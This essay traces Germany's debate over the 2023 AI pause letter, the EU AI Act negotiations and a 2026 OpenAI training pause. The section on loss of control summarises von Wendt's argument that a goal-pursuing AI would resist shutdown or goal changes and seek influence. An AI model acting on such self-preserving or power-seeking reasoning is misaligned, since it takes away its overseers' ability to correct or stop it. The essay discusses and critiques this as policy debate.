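Nearly everybody in the German debate wanted some regulation of AI, including the people who signed the pause letter. A few researchers and the head of a data protection association also backed a pause. In April 2023, when Spies described the country's reaction as "muted", no German politician had called for one. The harder fight was over how strictly the European Union should regulate models such as GPT-4, and it lasted until December. German industry and eventually the federal government wanted weaker rules than the European Parliament did.

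### Signing without expecting a pause

Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University, signed the letter and explained why in the Humboldt Foundation's 2023 interview *Europe must invest in AI*. He wanted people to use the pause to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks. He said more than six months would be better, but that it was unrealistic to hold the technology back for so long. The letter mattered to him because it had started a public debate.

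Hoos was also worried about ownership, because Microsoft and Google led the field almost alone. He wanted the EU to spend about 10 billion euros on a "CERN for AI", a public research centre named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, which would help produce public language models that could compete with GPT-4. His model was Airbus, which most experts had once given no chance against Boeing. The plan was compatible with a six-month pause, because the letter would have let Europe catch up to GPT-4's level. Over a longer period, a strong European developer would be one more competitor in the race that the letter was meant to slow.

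By December 2023 Hoos wanted more than a pause. At the Science Media Center's press briefing *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), he said that research aimed at creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, should be banned. He thought society was not ready to handle such a machine responsibly, however near or far it was. Kristian Kersting, a machine-learning professor in Darmstadt, thought AGI was a long way off but suspected that German law might already forbid it, since it forbids cloning. He wanted to hear lawyers' views on this. They would probably disagree, because the German ban on cloning concerns human embryos.

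Thomas Spaeing chairs the BvD, a German association of data protection officers. He argued in the BvD's *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023) that nobody was doing the necessary planning and checking while laboratories raced. Most of the press release repeats the letter, but it adds a reason from his members' work. Data protection officers have to tell companies whether they may use a system, and the standard, tested procedures they need for that did not exist for the new models.

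Ute Schmid, professor of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg, signed the open letter although she thought a halt to research was not feasible. She told Alexander Jungkunz, in a newspaper article of 24 April 2023, that it was high time for researchers, companies and politicians to discuss what they expected from AI and what needed regulating. Her main fear was disinformation. Anyone can ask a chatbot for propaganda, and the results may end up in the training data for later models. She also wanted Germany to keep developing AI so that it would not become merely a customer of other countries.

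The same article quotes Peter Dabrock, a theologian in Erlangen who chaired the Ethics Council before Buyx. He said he did not want to accuse such worldly signatories of naively thinking that all programmers would shut their laptops for six months. Like Schmid, however, he read the letter as a call for science, business and politics to form alliances while they could still shape the technology, and he expected a flood of fake information. The two agreed on almost everything, but she signed the letter and he mocked its central demand, so counting signatures is a poor way to find out how many Germans wanted laboratories to stop.

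Being quoted on the subject is even weaker evidence of a person's position. The University of Würzburg's *A break for artificial intelligence* (2023) announced that the Bavarian AI Network had quoted Eric Hilgendorf, a law professor at the university, in a report on the letter, but this does not show whether he supported or opposed it.

### The case from loss of control

The fullest German argument for a moratorium came a year later from Karl von Wendt, who has a doctorate on AI and writes novels under the name Karl Olsberg. Reinhard Heil interviewed him for a journal of technology assessment in March 2024 (Heil and von Wendt). He begins with the example of hiring a builder. The client may fail to explain what he wants, the builder may prefer to do less work for the money, and defects may show up only years later. Von Wendt thinks all three problems are worse with AI, because we understand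 it less well than we understand people and cannot sue it.

He then considers a system that pursues a goal and can include itself in its plans. If someone switches it off or changes its goal, it will not reach the original goal. Preventing both is therefore useful for almost any goal, and so is gaining influence. The system needs neither malice nor consciousness to act this way.

Von Wendt accepted that GPT-4 was not yet such a system. But nobody knew where the threshold lay, so he wanted developers to give up general AI until they knew how to control it. They could put the money into specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins. He supported a moratorium because anything that slowed the "race across a minefield" would help.

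The weakest step is assuming that future systems will pursue one goal that consistently. He shows what such a system would have reason to do, but not that training will produce one. His remark about GPT-4 is also out of date, because developers now sell models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which makes his scenario less remote than it was in 2024.

Heil objected that German institutions, including the Ethics Council, had studied the risks of AI intensively, but he agreed that uncontrollable AI had received less attention. He also cited Sascha Lobo, a columnist who had criticised the Council's Opinion and who suspected that AI companies like to talk about distant dangers because it distracts from present ones. Von Wendt replied that people should examine the arguments and stop guessing at motives.

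### Could anybody enforce a pause?

In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at Buyx's university, accepted one of the letter's premises, saying that probably nobody knew how to make extremely powerful systems reliably honest and harmless. But he thought a worldwide moratorium was impossible to enforce, and wanted developers to improve the technology and its safeguards together, step by step.

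The Bundestag's digital committee asked Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, and other experts in writing what they thought of the letter. He answered in May 2023 that a moratorium can be a good idea if all relevant players take part and it lasts long enough for sensible regulation. He saw no chance that all of them would take part, given the tensions with Russia and China and the competition within the West. He added that a moratorium led by the West alone might also spread unsafe systems from countries that ignored it.

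Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, addressed such objections in a public discussion on 27 April 2023, which the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published as *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?* Tegmark said that training needs data, talented people and computing power. Data fit on a small drive, he said, and registering every researcher would be "Orwellian", but only a few companies can afford the huge server farms. He argued that governments could therefore require chip sellers to know their customers, much as a German who ordered 30 tons of explosives would attract attention.

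He replied that China's government had regulated its AI companies more than the West had, because it feared losing control of them. He also said China was more than six months behind, so a short pause would barely change the balance of power. For the rest of the world, he suggested starting with whatever minimum standards American regulators would accept and building on those.

Tegmark's point about computing power is a good answer to the objection that nobody could detect violations of a pause. It does not show that governments would agree to a pause or punish violators, which is what Hacker doubted. Chinese developers have also narrowed the gap since 2023, so the reply that they lag behind is weaker today.

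### Too short, and a distraction?

Gasser and Hacker both thought six months was too short for legislation. The EU had already been working on its AI law for two years, and Hacker pointed out that it still could not agree on generative AI. Tegmark's best reply was to put the burden of proof on AI companies. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in Germany must wait until it can prove the vaccine is safe. Under the same rule for AI, the length of a pause would depend on the companies' evidence rather than on how fast parliaments work. But this is a stricter proposal than a six-month pause, since the pause could last for years.

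Gasser also complained that the letter drew attention away from more useful work. It invoked AGI and the successors of GPT-4, although ChatGPT already spread misinformation and bias. It also distracted from existing tools, such as a 70-page guideline on bias from the American standards institute NIST. He wanted bans on some uses, such as autonomous weapons, and risk management from development to use, with stricter duties where more was at stake. This included independent audits, but he warned that experts cannot judge all the effects on society and that disadvantaged groups need a say.

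Tegmark answered that nobody refuses to discuss climate change because it distracts from traffic accidents. He said people spend so little time on any AI risk that attention to all of them could grow. This is plausible for the public but less so for a parliamentary committee with a full agenda. In the EU, though, the letter does not seem to have drawn attention away from present harms. The members of the European Parliament working on the AI law called it unnecessarily alarmist in an open letter of their own, but took it as another sign that politicians had to focus on the subject. They promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a global summit.

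The media scholar Roberto Simanowski read the letter more kindly in *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (Blätter, 2023), as a lesson from Facebook, which had grown faster than its managers could understand the risks. He thought this lesson was hard to argue for in Germany, where health offices had sent pandemic data by fax and slogans for more speed were popular. One of his examples was Lobo, who had said in April that Germany must now "embrace AI with full force".

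### Government, parliament and industry

Germany's governing coalition in 2023, made up of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, had listed AI as a key field for the country's future in its 2021 agreement. Its health minister, Karl Lauterbach, expected great benefits from chatbots but wanted regulators to test them before doctors and patients relied on them, as Jungkunz's newspaper reported alongside the article. Tabea Rößner, a Green who chaired the digital committee, opened its hearing on 24 May 2023 by expressing hope for generative AI "Made in Europe" under clear rules, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023).

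Industry representatives at that hearing worried more about the rules than about the models. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, compared the draft to holding computer manufacturers responsible for the nasty letters people write on their machines. Rasmus Rothe of the KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, conceded there were long-term risks but said nobody knew what they would look like in two or five years. He proposed private inspection bodies, like those that test German cars, and expert review of high-risk uses.

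Catelijne Muller, who heads the Dutch organisation ALLAI, came closest to the spirit of the pause letter. She said that if it were technically impossible to build a car with brakes, people would give up the car rather than the brakes. She added that most people had not heard of these systems a few months earlier, so society could wait until someone had dealt with the risks. But she was talking about using the systems, and did not ask anyone to stop training them.

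Some Germans thought it was too early even for regulation. Christoph Meinel, head of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that Germans should first put their energy into building AI, because it was too new for permanent answers (quoted at length in Spies). The digital industry association Bitkom did not go that far, but its president, Achim Berg, warned on 11 May that too much regulation would drive AI out of Europe (Bitkom 2023). In a statement Bitkom published on 14 June, he demanded that the law not become an "AI prevention act".

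The same day, KI Bundesverband (2023) proposed a general duty to label AI-generated content and accepted strict requirements for critical infrastructure, but found the high-risk category too broad. Its chairman and chief executive also signed the *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), in which European business leaders asked for "proportionate" regulation that would help Europe compete. None of these statements endorses a pause.

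### Germany and the AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in spring 2021. The draft sorted systems by risk, from banned uses to harmless ones, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. A model like GPT-4 is hard to place in this scheme because the same model can write a birthday card or sort job applications. Even ordinary systems were hard to place. Spies cites a German study that put 18 per cent of a sample in the high-risk class and could not classify another 40 per cent.

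The Parliament therefore wanted separate duties for the developers of foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. Developers would have to test for foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, reduce those risks with the help of independent experts, and document any that remained. Two committees backed this on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament did so on 14 June.

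Hacker supported minimum standards for every model but wanted formal risk management only for particular uses. He argued that a bolt has to meet aerospace standards if it goes into a spacecraft, but not if a hardware shop sells it. Checking every conceivable use of a model would be nearly impossible, and only companies like Google and Microsoft could afford to try.

Ulrike von Luxburg, who researches machine learning in Tübingen, had the opposite worry. In *Regulierung von KI*, a June 2023 briefing from the Science Media Center, she said the draft mostly required the makers of language models to be careful and document everything. She said that no method could really explain what a large neural network does, and that she knew of no German authority with the staff and expertise to check the companies' claims. Supporters of a pause could have used these points to argue against relying on regulation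 alone.

In October, Bitkom (2023) asked Germany and France to join forces against rigid rules in the final negotiations. In November the two governments and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They wanted to regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself, which was close to Andrulis's position in May. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) called for "thoroughness before speed" and for keeping the risk-based approach. In Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, associations representing 16,500 writers and translators protested against Germany's position to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and two of his ministers.

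The three governments lost on the main point. Under the December 2023 deal, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, protect them against attack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. The deal kept codes only as a way for companies to show that they meet these binding duties. Von Wendt was glad that the German demand had failed, but doubted that anyone could evaluate systems that nobody understands.

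The final Act, dated 13 June 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The pause letter had set no such threshold. Developers who cross it take on legal duties but do not have to halt their work. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in the EU, but it cannot order a laboratory in California to stop training.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can fine their developers from August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company handles models that the Act covers, including the legal thresholds for computing power. The Act required member states to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but the Bundestag was still holding a hearing on Germany's bill to implement the Act on 23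 March 2026. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Marvin Pawelczyk, 2026) gives Bitkom's view of the bill for that hearing.

### The enforcement objection after OpenAI's pause

No general pause followed the letter, but in 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what works. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, while the company secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI had also introduced a rule requiring staff to stop a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

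Dabrock's joke about the laptops is therefore less convincing now, because a leading company can interrupt its most important work and restart it without waiting for its rivals. Tegmark had said that a chief executive who paused alone would be "crushed" by the competition. A two-week break does not disprove this, because a rival gains little in that time.

Gasser and Hacker doubted that everybody could be made to stop, and they still look right. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The pause letter had asked for a halt that outsiders could verify, but OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it was over.

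OpenAI's pause resembles Tegmark's vaccine rule more than a fixed six-month break, because work was to resume once the safeguards were good enough. Unlike a vaccine maker, which has to convince a regulator, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.
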